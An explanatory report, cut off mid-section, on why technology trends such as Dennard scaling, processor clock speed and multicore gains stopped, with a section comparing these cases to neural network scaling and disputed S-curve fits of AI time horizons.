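# When Technologies Stop Scaling: Dennard Scaling, Moore's Law and Other Cases, and What They Suggest for Neural Networks

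## Trend lines, scaling rules and what it means for one to stop

Some technologies improve at a steady rate for decades and then slow down or stop. Examples include processor clock speed, the density of transistors on a chip, the density of data on a hard disk, the size and efficiency of steam power plants, and the speed of airliners. People come to rely on such trends while they last. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) points out that the chip industry planned its research cycles around the expected doubling of transistor counts. Since about 2019, neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved in a similarly regular way as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and computation. The older cases may offer hints about how long this can continue.

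In this report, a technology has stopped scaling in a specified quantity when that quantity's rate of improvement falls to a small fraction of its earlier rate and stays there. A slowdown of two or three years doesn't count. The technology can still improve in other ways, as a processor can while its clock speed stays the same.

People often call the steady phase "linear scaling". The phrase usually means that the points fell on a straight line on a chart with at least one logarithmic axis, not that the quantity rose by equal amounts each year. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (1, 2, 3, 4).

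### Chips and neural networks in brief

A transistor on a modern chip is a switch with no moving parts. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, when a third terminal, the gate, carries enough voltage to form a conducting channel in the silicon between them. The voltage at which this happens is the threshold voltage. Below it the transistor is off, although a small leakage current still flows. Several transistors wired together make a logic circuit, and a processor contains a great many such circuits.

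A clock signal synchronizes a processor's circuits. Each circuit has to finish its computation before the next tick, so transistors that switch faster allow the ticks to be closer together. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second, which is three billion for a 3-gigahertz processor.

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly, many times over. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, so lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gives a figure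 of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### A rule, a trend and a power law

The word "scaling" covers three different things.

A scaling rule describes how changing a given quantity affects performance or cost. The best-known example is Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, it switches faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant (National Research Council, *Dennard Scaling and Implications*, 2012).

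A trend over time is a regular rate of improvement per year. An example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. It includes neither a method for achieving the doubling nor an estimate of what it will cost.

In a power law, multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the result by the same factor. After studying aircraft production, Theodore Wright proposed a power law in 1936 in which the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. The fitted scaling laws of neural networks are also roughly power laws. A scaling rule can take this form too, so the categories overlap.

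An invented chip shows all three at once.

| Year | Width of a component | Components per unit of area | Research spending to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 100 |
| 12 | 1 | 64 | 1,000 |

The scaling rule links width to the number of components that fit in a given area. Halving the width lets four components fit where one did, and this holds in any year because it is geometry. The trend links the year to the number of components, which quadruples every four years. The power law links spending to the number of components, and here ten times the money buys four times as many.

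On ordinary axes, the three relationships have different shapes. The plot of components against years curves upward, with three quarters of the rise in the last four years. The plot against spending rises more and more slowly. The first 9 extra units of money add 3 components, or one for every 3 units, while the last 900 add 48, or about one for every 19. The plot against width drops steeply and then flattens. The trend over years becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and the other two become straight lines when both axes are.

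Most people see the straight line plotted against years, which doesn't show spending. Spending had to rise a thousandfold to keep that line straight. If nobody will spend ten times more again by year 16, the trend will break even though the scaling rule still holds. The rule can also fail while engineers keep the trend going by other means, at a different cost.

Past data often cannot distinguish a trend from a power law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain why in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, building on a point that Sahal made in 1979. If the logarithm of the input grows by *r* each year and the power law has exponent *ω*, the logarithm of the result changes by *ω* × *r* each year, which is a trend. (In the table *ω* is about 0.6, since 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4.) Across 51 products and technologies, forecasts from time alone and forecasts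 from cumulative production did about equally well, because production had mostly grown along a smooth exponential. In an earlier test on 62 technologies, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that Wright's power law gave the best forecasts of six candidates. Even there, causation may run partly the other way, since a falling price also leads people to buy more. The two descriptions give different forecasts only when the input stops growing at its usual rate.

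Neural networks are an extreme example of what a logarithmic axis can hide. In 2020 OpenAI published charts in which loss falls in a straight line as training compute rises, with both axes logarithmic. Forethought calculates from one of them that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took a million times more compute. The exponent is about 0.05, so each halving of the loss requires about twenty doublings of compute. In a later OpenAI chart, for its reasoning model o1, only the compute axis is logarithmic. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rises in a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor.

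The spending may still be justified, because loss is a technical measure and a small drop in it might be worth a great deal to users. According to the same essay, real-world impact may grow much faster than the quality measures do. The charts show that the improvement was predictable, but not that it was cheap.

### S-curves and their early part

Exponential growth always ends, and the usual picture of how it ends is the S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve. Its growth rate at any moment is *k* × (1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the present level, *L* the ceiling and *k* the starting rate. With a ceiling of 100 and a starting rate of 40 percent, the growth rate is 39.6 percent at a level of 1 and 38 percent at 5, and it doesn't fall to 20 percent until 50, the turning point. Ordinary measurements are too noisy to distinguish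 39.6 percent from 40. On a logarithmic axis, the curve runs straight and then bends towards the horizontal, so it doesn't look like an S.

Even better data may not show where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would not show where the ceiling is. Real processes can behave similarly if whatever will eventually slow them has not yet had any effect.

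Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point too close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving along with the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Similarly, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that standard fits put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30 percent of the curve.

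An argument of this kind began over AI in 2026. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Its original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. The paper conceded that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. Where METR's fit minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the paper's minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few latest and largest values. The next model released was above the paper's curve, as the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts.

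That failed fit doesn't prove that the growth is exponential. A reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curves, including one that levels off, fit the data equally well. METR's plot did stay exponential up to its last point, in May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) don't dispute this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They do note that the time horizon it plots is a statistical estimate, unlike a transistor count. By their analysis, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so a measure can stop being usable while the technology is still improving.

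### Several S-curves in a row

A long straight trend may consist of many short S-curves. Particle accelerators are the standard example. From 1930 on, each type of machine raised the attainable energy exponentially until it reached its limit, and then a new type took over. The line along the tops of these curves was also exponential, rising ten-billion-fold in 60 years, according to *Big and Small* (2010). Muir and colleagues similarly describe the hard disk trend as a series of five storage technologies.

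Even transistor density may have grown in waves. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found six waves in the density of each year's densest Fairchild or Intel chip from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Their method for locating the waves was biased towards finding flat stretches, and six curves have many parameters for so short a series. However, the six waves still did better than an exponential with one change in growth rate on a statistical test that penalises extra parameters. If they are right, growth paused several times and then resumed, and those pauses could have been mistaken for the end.

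Technologies can also build on one another instead of replacing one another. Ge and colleagues treat a language model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially up to the first turning point, keeps growing at a declining percentage rate as one component after another matures, and goes flat after the last. Further growth then requires another component, and past arrivals don't guarantee that one will come. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next.

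### What to ask of a stop

Because the curve gives so little warning before a trend stops, the useful evidence is in the mechanism behind the trend. Four questions help find that evidence, and they apply to power plants as well as processors.

- Which quantity stopped? The answer has to be narrow, because "computers" or "aircraft" never stopped improving in every respect.
- What was the limit? It may have been physical, or economic, where the next step was possible but cost more than it returned. Or customers may simply not have wanted more.
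- What replaced it? Sometimes a new technology continued the same trend, and sometimes engineers turned to improving a different quantity.
- What did users lose? A faster clock speeds up an old program without any change to the program. A replacement that delivers the same gain only to people who rewrite their software is worth less to everyone else.

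## Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

From 1979 to 2004, the clock speed of Intel's processors for personal computers rose from 5 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, put the increase at more than 750 times in 25 years, or about 30 percent a year. Clock speed then almost stopped rising. Engineers kept making transistors smaller and fitting more of them on each chip, but by about 2004 they could no longer lower the voltages to match.

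### The rules of 1974

The scaling rules came out of a search for cheaper memory. In 1970 IBM wanted a chip to fill the gap between magnetic disks, which were cheap but slow, and main memory, which was fast but cost about a thousand times more per bit than IBM's target. To reach that target, IBM needed transistors about five times smaller than existing ones. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalls that the IBM team decided to shrink a transistor it already understood instead of designing a new one. Within days Robert Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had worked out what else would have to change. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) gave the full account, with measurements, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

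A transistor can't be shrunk just by moving the source and the drain closer together. Each is surrounded by a depletion region, which contains almost no mobile charge. In a short enough transistor, the drain's depletion region reaches under the gate, the threshold voltage drops, and the gate loses control of the current. In a typical commercial transistor of the early 1970s, this ruled out channels much shorter than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

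Dennard's team avoided the problem by changing three things at once. For a chosen scaling factor κ, the rules are:

- Divide every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer between the gate and the silicon.
- Divide every voltage by κ, including the threshold voltage.
- Multiply the doping, which is the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon, by κ.

The width of a depletion region varies with the square root of the ratio of voltage to doping. That ratio falls by a factor of κ², so the region shrinks by a factor of κ, like the transistor's other dimensions. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same at every corresponding point. Electrons therefore move as fast as before, and the insulator is under no extra electrical stress.

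The effects on speed and power follow from the unchanged field. The charge per unit of channel area depends on the gate voltage divided by the insulator's thickness. Both have fallen by a factor of κ, so the charge per unit area is unchanged. The charge also moves at the same speed, but the channel is 1/κ as wide, so it carries 1/κ of the current. This current switches the next transistor by charging its gate. The gate's capacitance, the charge it takes per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it also falls by a factor of κ. The remaining results come from multiplying and dividing these quantities.

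| Quantity | How it follows | Multiplied by | With κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current *I* | Same charge density and speed, narrower channel | 1/κ | 1/5 |
| Capacitance *C* | Area ÷ thickness | 1/κ | 1/5 |
| Switching delay | *C* × *V* ÷ *I* | 1/κ | 1/5 |
| Power per transistor | *V* × *I* | 1/κ² | 1/25 |
| Area per transistor | Length × width | 1/κ² | 1/25 |
| Power per unit of area | Power ÷ area | 1 | 1 |

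With κ = 5, a chip of the same size could hold 25 times as many circuits, each five times faster, and give off no more heat.

To test the rules, the team made two sets of transistors, one scaled down from the other by κ = 5. The channel length shrank from about 5 micrometres to about 1, and the gate insulator from 1,000 ångströms to 200 (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). When the team plotted current against voltage, with both scales reduced by five for the smaller transistor, its curves looked much like the larger one's. Dennard and colleagues attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they didn't know the channel lengths precisely. More accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10 percent less easily through the more heavily doped silicon. The threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five, as the rules required.

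When Dennard presented the work at a conference in 1972, many engineers thought that 1,000 ångströms was close to the thinnest practical insulator, and the audience laughed at the mention of 200 ångströms. The industry later made insulators more than ten times thinner than that.

The paper also showed that scaling would not make the wires between transistors faster. A wire that is κ times shorter, but also κ times narrower and thinner, has κ times the resistance. Its capacitance falls by κ, so a signal takes just as long to travel along it, while the transistors at either end switch faster. Each unit of the wire's cross-section also carries κ times more current, which can damage the metal. Engineers overcame much of this with methods that Critchlow lists as keeping wires thick as they became narrower, adding layers of wiring, and using copper in place of earlier materials.

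### One generation, with and without lower voltage

Chipmakers typically shrank transistors by a factor of 1.4 per generation to double the number that fit in a given area (1.4² ≈ 2). By the mid-1980s, most processors used CMOS circuits, which draw almost no power except when they switch. Each gate (a small logic circuit) uses roughly *C* × *V*² × *f* of power, where *C* is the capacitance it charges, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed. Multiplying this by the number of gates per unit of area gives the power density. How power density changes from one generation to the next depends on whether the voltage falls as the transistors shrink.

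| One generation, κ = 1.4 | Voltage scaled | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit of area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.51 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 1.96 |

With the voltage fixed, every generation doubles the heat from each square millimetre, so a chip that gave off 50 watts would give off about 200 watts two generations later. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected the same fourfold rise in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006).

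Designers can avoid the extra heat, but then they lose most of the benefit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes a case in which the old circuit, shrunk by a factor of 1.4 and run 1.4 times faster at the old voltage, takes up half the area and draws the same power as before. The other half of the chip has to stay empty, or at least switched off. Performance then improves only 1.4-fold in that generation, whereas full Dennard scaling would have improved it almost threefold (twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times faster).

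### Leakage and the threshold voltage

The supply voltage stopped falling because the threshold voltage had to stop falling first. Dennard and colleagues had identified the cause in 1974, when they wrote that the transistor's behaviour below the threshold voltage does not scale.

The gate controls an energy barrier between the source and the drain. When the transistor is off, the barrier is higher than the energy of a typical electron. But heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, by a factor of about 2.7 for every *kT*/*q* volts, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. At room temperature, *kT*/*q* is about 26 millivolts. Reducing the current these electrons carry tenfold takes 2.3 times that, or about 60 millivolts.

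The transistor's dimensions do not appear in that expression. If an engineer divides every length and voltage by κ, the 60 millivolts do not change.

This is the best case, because a real gate doesn't control the barrier perfectly. The National Research Council corrects for this with a factor of about 1.3, which raises the figure to 78 millivolts. At 100°C, the same formula gives about 96 millivolts, so a round 100 millivolts per tenfold change is reasonable for a hot processor.

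If engineers lower the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts, leakage current grows tenfold at the round figure of 100 millivolts per tenfold change. It grows 19-fold at 78 millivolts per tenfold change, and 46-fold in an ideal transistor at room temperature. Leakage grows by the largest factor in the ideal transistor, but that transistor also leaks far less than the others at any given threshold.

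Thresholds used to be around 800 millivolts, high enough that leakage hardly mattered. A hypothetical chip with a 1-volt supply and 100 million switched-off transistors, each one micrometre wide, shows how long leakage could stay negligible as thresholds fell. Its leakage rises tenfold for every 100-millivolt drop in threshold and would reach about 1 microampere per transistor at a threshold of zero, roughly the council's figure.

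| Threshold voltage | Leakage per transistor | Leakage power of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 800 millivolts | 0.00001 nanoamperes | 0.000001 watts |
| 500 millivolts | 0.01 nanoamperes | 0.001 watts |
| 300 millivolts | 1 nanoampere | 0.1 watts |
| 200 millivolts | 10 nanoamperes | 1 watt |
| 100 millivolts | 100 nanoamperes | 10 watts |

As the threshold voltage falls from 800 millivolts to 300, leakage grows a hundred-thousandfold but still comes to only a tenth of a watt. Lowering the threshold by another 200 millivolts brings it to 10 watts, and a newer chip would leak even more because it would have more transistors. A chart of processor performance could therefore show steady improvement for decades while the leakage that would end the trend grew exponentially. Sandberg and colleagues' point about data from before a turning point applies here, except that anyone who knew the leakage formula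 could calculate what was coming.

Keeping the threshold voltage fixed also limits how far the supply voltage can fall, because the current a transistor can deliver depends roughly on the difference between the two. With a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the difference is 0.9 volts. Dividing only the supply by 1.4 lowers it by 29 percent but lowers the difference by 38 percent, so the transistor is slower than it would be under the scaling rules.

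Designers therefore had to trade leakage against speed. A low threshold voltage wastes power in transistors that are off, while a high one requires a higher supply voltage to reach the same speed, which increases the power used in switching. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that total power for a given speed is lowest when leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching. On this view, designers deliberately accepted the large rise in leakage to keep total power down. The best threshold also hardly changed over much of the useful range. For a simple circuit of the time, it was 189 millivolts with a 0.7-volt supply and 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply.

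Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length, which in those years was still roughly the size of the smallest features. The IBM paper of 2006 put the turning point at the 90-nanometre node, where fast processors ran at 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance. Horowitz and colleagues put the slowdown in supply voltage scaling somewhat earlier, at 130 nanometres in general and 180 for the fastest processors. So voltage scaling ended gradually over two or three generations, by about 2004.

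Manufacturing made the problem harder because transistors from the same production process varied in threshold voltage. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues estimated this variation at about 100 millivolts, enough for a tenfold spread in leakage. Designers had to allow for the leakiest chips. Dennard and colleagues estimated that without the variation, a chip could have used half the energy per operation at the same speed.

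Cooling the chip would help, since the 60 millivolts are proportional to absolute temperature. In their 1974 paper, Dennard's team considered dividing the temperature by κ too, which for κ = 5 would mean running a chip at about −213°C. They rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, so current would no longer follow the scaling rule, and because they wanted devices that worked at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, the cost of refrigeration usually outweighs the benefit for small and medium-sized computers, though it might be worthwhile in a large computing centre.

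A different kind of transistor could in principle have continued the trend, as new types of particle accelerator did. But the same limit applies to any switch that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier, including transistors made from carbon nanotubes or graphene. The council cites a comparison of exotic materials in which the best gave only about a twofold improvement at the same power. Switches based on quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through a barrier instead of over it, could in theory turn on more sharply. But they tend to carry little current, so they would probably be slow.

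Dennard's team identified leakage thirty years before it became a problem for processors, but they raised it as a threat to dynamic memory, not to processors. Dynamic memory stores each bit as a small charge, which drains away through a transistor that is supposed to be off.

### The gate insulator

The rules also require the gate insulator to become thinner in every generation. By 2006 IBM's researchers were working with designs in which it was 1.15 nanometres thick, only a few atoms. At that thickness electrons tunnel through the insulator, creating a current between the gate and the channel in addition to the leakage between source and drain. This current grows very steeply as the insulator gets thinner. In their 2006 paper Dennard and colleagues wrote that the thinning would go no further unless a new material succeeded.

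The insulator must provide enough capacitance for the gate's voltage to draw charge into the channel. Capacitance depends on the insulator's thickness and its dielectric constant, usually written *k* (unrelated to the scaling factor κ). A layer of material with five times the dielectric constant of silicon dioxide can be five times as thick and have the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a "high-k" insulator based on hafnium, along with metal gates.

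The change of material kept gate current acceptable as transistors shrank, but it did not solve the more serious problem, which was that thermal energy still carried some electrons over the barrier between source and drain. Transistor density kept improving after 2007, but clock speed did not start rising again.

### Twenty years of departures from the rules

According to Horowitz and colleagues, the power density of processors rose about thirtyfold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. It would have stayed constant if chipmakers had followed Dennard's rules. Processors were therefore already running hot when voltage scaling ended.

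The industry first departed from Dennard's scaling rules on voltage, for commercial reasons. Early chips of this type ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the 1970s customers wanted chips that worked alongside an established family of 5-volt circuits, so the industry settled on 5 volts and kept it for at least 15 years while transistors shrank repeatedly. Critchlow describes how systems and marketing staff resisted when engineers began to consider 3.3 volts in the mid-1980s, because of the money already invested in 5-volt parts. The industry could delay lowering the voltage because CMOS chips used much less power. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar one in the older design. Four generations of shrinking at 5 volts used up that saving.

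From the mid-1990s to the 130-nanometre node, supply voltage roughly followed feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre, so a process with 0.25-micrometre features ran on about 2.5 volts. In their 2006 paper, however, Dennard and colleagues describe voltage as falling only with the square root of channel length. Part of the difference may be that the two accounts compare voltage with different lengths. Channels had become shorter than the feature size (50 to 70 nanometres at the 90-nanometre node), so a voltage that kept pace with feature size was still falling too slowly for the channel.

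Clock speed rose faster than the scaling rules called for. Transistors that switch 1.4 times faster allow a clock that is 1.4 times faster, but designers doubled the clock in each generation. Even if voltage falls as the rules require, the extra speed raises power density by 43 percent per generation.

Chip designers raised clock speeds by having processors do less work per tick. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, a kind of assembly line in which each stage has one tick to finish its part. Splitting the work into more and shorter stages allows shorter ticks. Engineers measure the length of a tick in gate delays, the time that one simple circuit takes to switch four copies of itself. A tick lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003 and 2004, according to the National Research Council.

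Clock speed therefore rose much faster than the scaling rule alone would have allowed. Critchlow estimated that the clock speed of leading processors rose about 3,000-fold in 25 years, while transistors improved only about 100-fold over a similar period. The remaining factor of 30 came from better circuits, CMOS, more functions on each chip and better processor designs. Using the clock speed trend to measure Dennard scaling would thus overestimate its effect.

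This other source of speed also had a limit. Once a tick was down to about 12 gate delays, shortening it further added power, complexity and design cost but hardly any performance. Processors were already using much more energy per instruction. The council compares Intel's Pentium 4 with its much simpler i486, introduced in 1989. If Intel had built both with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times faster but drawn 23 times more power, using about 4 times more energy per instruction.

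Both sources of faster clocks ran out within a few years of each other. By then, processors were producing almost as much heat as ordinary cooling could handle. The council put the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts, and even approaching that limit required large heat sinks and local fans.

### Intel changes course in 2004

Intel had relied more heavily on raising clock speed than most chipmakers. The Pentium 4's design, known as NetBurst, used a long pipeline and a very fast clock, and according to a later AnandTech account, Intel still expected in 2002 to take it to 10 gigahertz. Intel introduced a 2.4-gigahertz version in April 2002 and announced a 3.4-gigahertz version in February 2004. Clock speed therefore grew about 21 percent a year between the two, already slower than the average since 1979.

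Intel also released Prescott, the Pentium 4 for the new 90-nanometre process, in February 2004. Its planned successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, were due in the second quarter of 2005. Intel cancelled both in May 2004, as The Register reported in *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004), and the engineers working on them moved to chips with two processor cores.

Intel did not mention heat when it first explained the cancellations. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told reporters that the two-core chips were far enough ahead to make Tejas and Jayhawk unnecessary, according to eWeek. IT World Canada quotes Kircos denying any engineering or manufacturing difficulty, and also cites reports that the cancelled chips drew even more power than Prescott.

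Intel's president, Paul Otellini, soon gave a different account. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* reports that he confirmed "thermal considerations" were behind the change and warned that Intel would otherwise have hit a "power wall". "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he said. Otellini's account is more credible because it was more embarrassing to give and fits the physics. The spokesman's version may also have been true, since a company with a replacement nearly ready has less reason to go ahead with a hot, expensive chip.

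Cost was part of this limit. CRN's *Hot Times Call For Cooler CPUs* estimated that the parts needed to power and cool an 80-watt processor cost roughly $32, most of it for the power supply and related components. Tejas would have drawn over 100 watts and required more expensive cooling. Intel could probably have built and cooled such a chip, but it sold processors to makers of ordinary desktop computers, and each further increase in clock speed would have cost them more than the last for a smaller benefit.

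In September 2004 Otellini told developers that megahertz had stood in for performance for about two decades. Otellini (2004), in *Keynote Transcript*, also declared Moore's law "alive and well" and showed a wafer of memory chips made with the next process, 65 nanometres. Both statements were accurate. Intel kept doubling transistor density with each generation, but the doubling no longer brought the increase in speed that it used to.

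In October 2004, Intel cancelled another chip, a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and stayed at 3.8 gigahertz, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004). It had planned to release the chip at the end of that year, then postponed it to 2005. To improve performance, the company instead planned to double the Pentium 4's cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor, from 1 megabyte to 2.

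### Clock speeds since 2004

Desktop processors eventually passed 4 gigahertz, then 5. AMD's have peaked at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, published in December 2026. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, from 2024, reaches 6.2 gigahertz.

Peak clock speeds rose from 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 to 6.2 in 2024, or about 2.5 percent a year, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. At 30 percent a year, the 2024 chip would have run at more than 700 gigahertz. Even the 2.5 percent figure overstates the growth, because 3.8 gigahertz was the Pentium 4's normal speed, while the peak figures for newer chips are "boost" speeds, which usually only one or two cores reach, and only while the chip is cool enough.

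The extra speed also took a lot of power. Intel rates the Core i9-14900KS at up to 253 watts, well over the 150 watts that Otellini thought impossible to sell and the 130 watts that the National Research Council gave as the limit of air cooling. Better coolers and customers willing to pay for them raised the power limit. But even with twenty years of transistor improvements, almost doubling that limit increased clock speed by only about 60 percent.

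The next chips are in the same range. AMD's Venice-X server processor will reportedly peak at 5.15 gigahertz (Roach, 2026, *AMD’s Venice-X CPU launches in 2027 with 1152 MB of 3D V-Cache*). A leaked document lists 5.5 gigahertz for the top model of Intel's next desktop line (TechPowerUp, *Intel Core Ultra 4000 "Nova Lake-S" Preliminary Specs Leaked*), and a single leaker has claimed more than 6 gigahertz for AMD's.

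## Multicore chips and graphics processors after 2005

After clock speeds levelled off, designers could still fit about twice as many transistors on a chip with each new manufacturing process. From about 2005 they used many of these transistors to put several cores on one chip. A core is a complete processor that runs its own sequence of instructions, so a chip with two cores can run two sequences at once.

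### Why two slower cores do more work per watt

Switching power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. A slower clock therefore saves power and also allows a lower voltage, because the transistors have more time to switch. If a designer lowers both by 20 percent, power falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or 51 percent of what it was. Two such cores draw about as much power as the original one and do 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be split between them.

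Real processors show a similar advantage. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) fitted a curve to the most power-efficient Intel and AMD cores of the 45-nanometre generation. On that curve, a core that scores 40 on a standard speed test needs about 30 watts, while one that scores 20 needs just under 10. Together, three of the slower cores use slightly less power than the fast one and have a combined score of 60.

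Slower cores also make better use of the chip's area. Pollack's rule is a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling a core's area makes it about 1.4 times faster, whereas adding a second core of the original size doubles the work the chip can do.

### Amdahl's law

Most programs contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, which limits how much multicore chips can speed them up. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made this his main argument against computers with many processors (Amdahl, 1967). He reported that about 40 percent of the instructions in typical computing jobs were "housekeeping" that managed data and seemed to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, the job would run only five to seven times faster.

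The paper has no equations, but engineers now write Amdahl's law as

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

where *f* is the fraction of the work that can be divided and *N* is the number of cores. Take a program that needs 100 minutes on one core and is 95 percent parallel. On 16 cores, the parallel 95 minutes shrink to about 6, but the other 5 minutes remain. The program finishes in about 11 minutes, roughly 9 times faster. With a million cores it would still take 5 minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times faster.

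| Parallel share | 2 cores | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

Amdahl also argued against multiple processors on economic grounds. In the 1960s, a computer's performance grew with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine gave four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and gave only 1.8 times the performance. By 2005, adding hardware to a single processor brought diminishing returns, and by the same comparison a second processor was the better option.

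Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. In a note on the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that larger problems can make the sequential share negligible. If the parallel part of the 100-minute program grows a hundredfold while the sequential part stays at 5 minutes, 16 cores run it 15.9 times faster than one core. So a user who wants a bigger job done in the same time can benefit from many more cores than one who wants the same job done sooner.

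### What ordinary programs lost

Faster clocks had sped up existing programs automatically, but a second core doesn't speed up a sequential program. A programmer has to find the parts that can run independently, rewrite the program to divide them among the cores, and make sure they don't interfere with one another. Some programs can't be divided well.

Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, estimated that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if performance had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003. This probably understates the loss, because 14 years of such doubling gives a 650-fold improvement. A 20-fold shortfall would therefore mean that cores in 2017 were more than 30 times faster than those of 2003, even though clock speeds had hardly changed.

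The number of cores did not double every two years either. Hill and Marty note that Apple's MacBook Pro had two cores in 2006 and four in 2017. Doubling every two years would have given it about 90. Intel's server chips, which handle many separate requests at once and so have more work to divide among cores, went from 2 cores to 28 in about a decade. Hill and Marty had modelled multicore designs in 2008, and later acknowledged underestimating the effect of losing Dennard scaling. Without it, more cores meant more power, and no kind of customer could accept repeated doublings of power.

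### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the fraction of a chip that has to stay off to keep the chip within its power limit, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, projected how large that fraction would become and how much performance it would cost. They combined three models:

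- A model of transistors gave the area, speed and power of future generations, from 45 nanometres down to 8. One version used the industry's own optimistic roadmap and another used more conservative forecasts.
- A model of cores, drawn from measurements of real processors, gave the least power and area needed for any level of performance.
- A model of whole chips extended Amdahl's law to include memory delays and different mixes of large and small cores.

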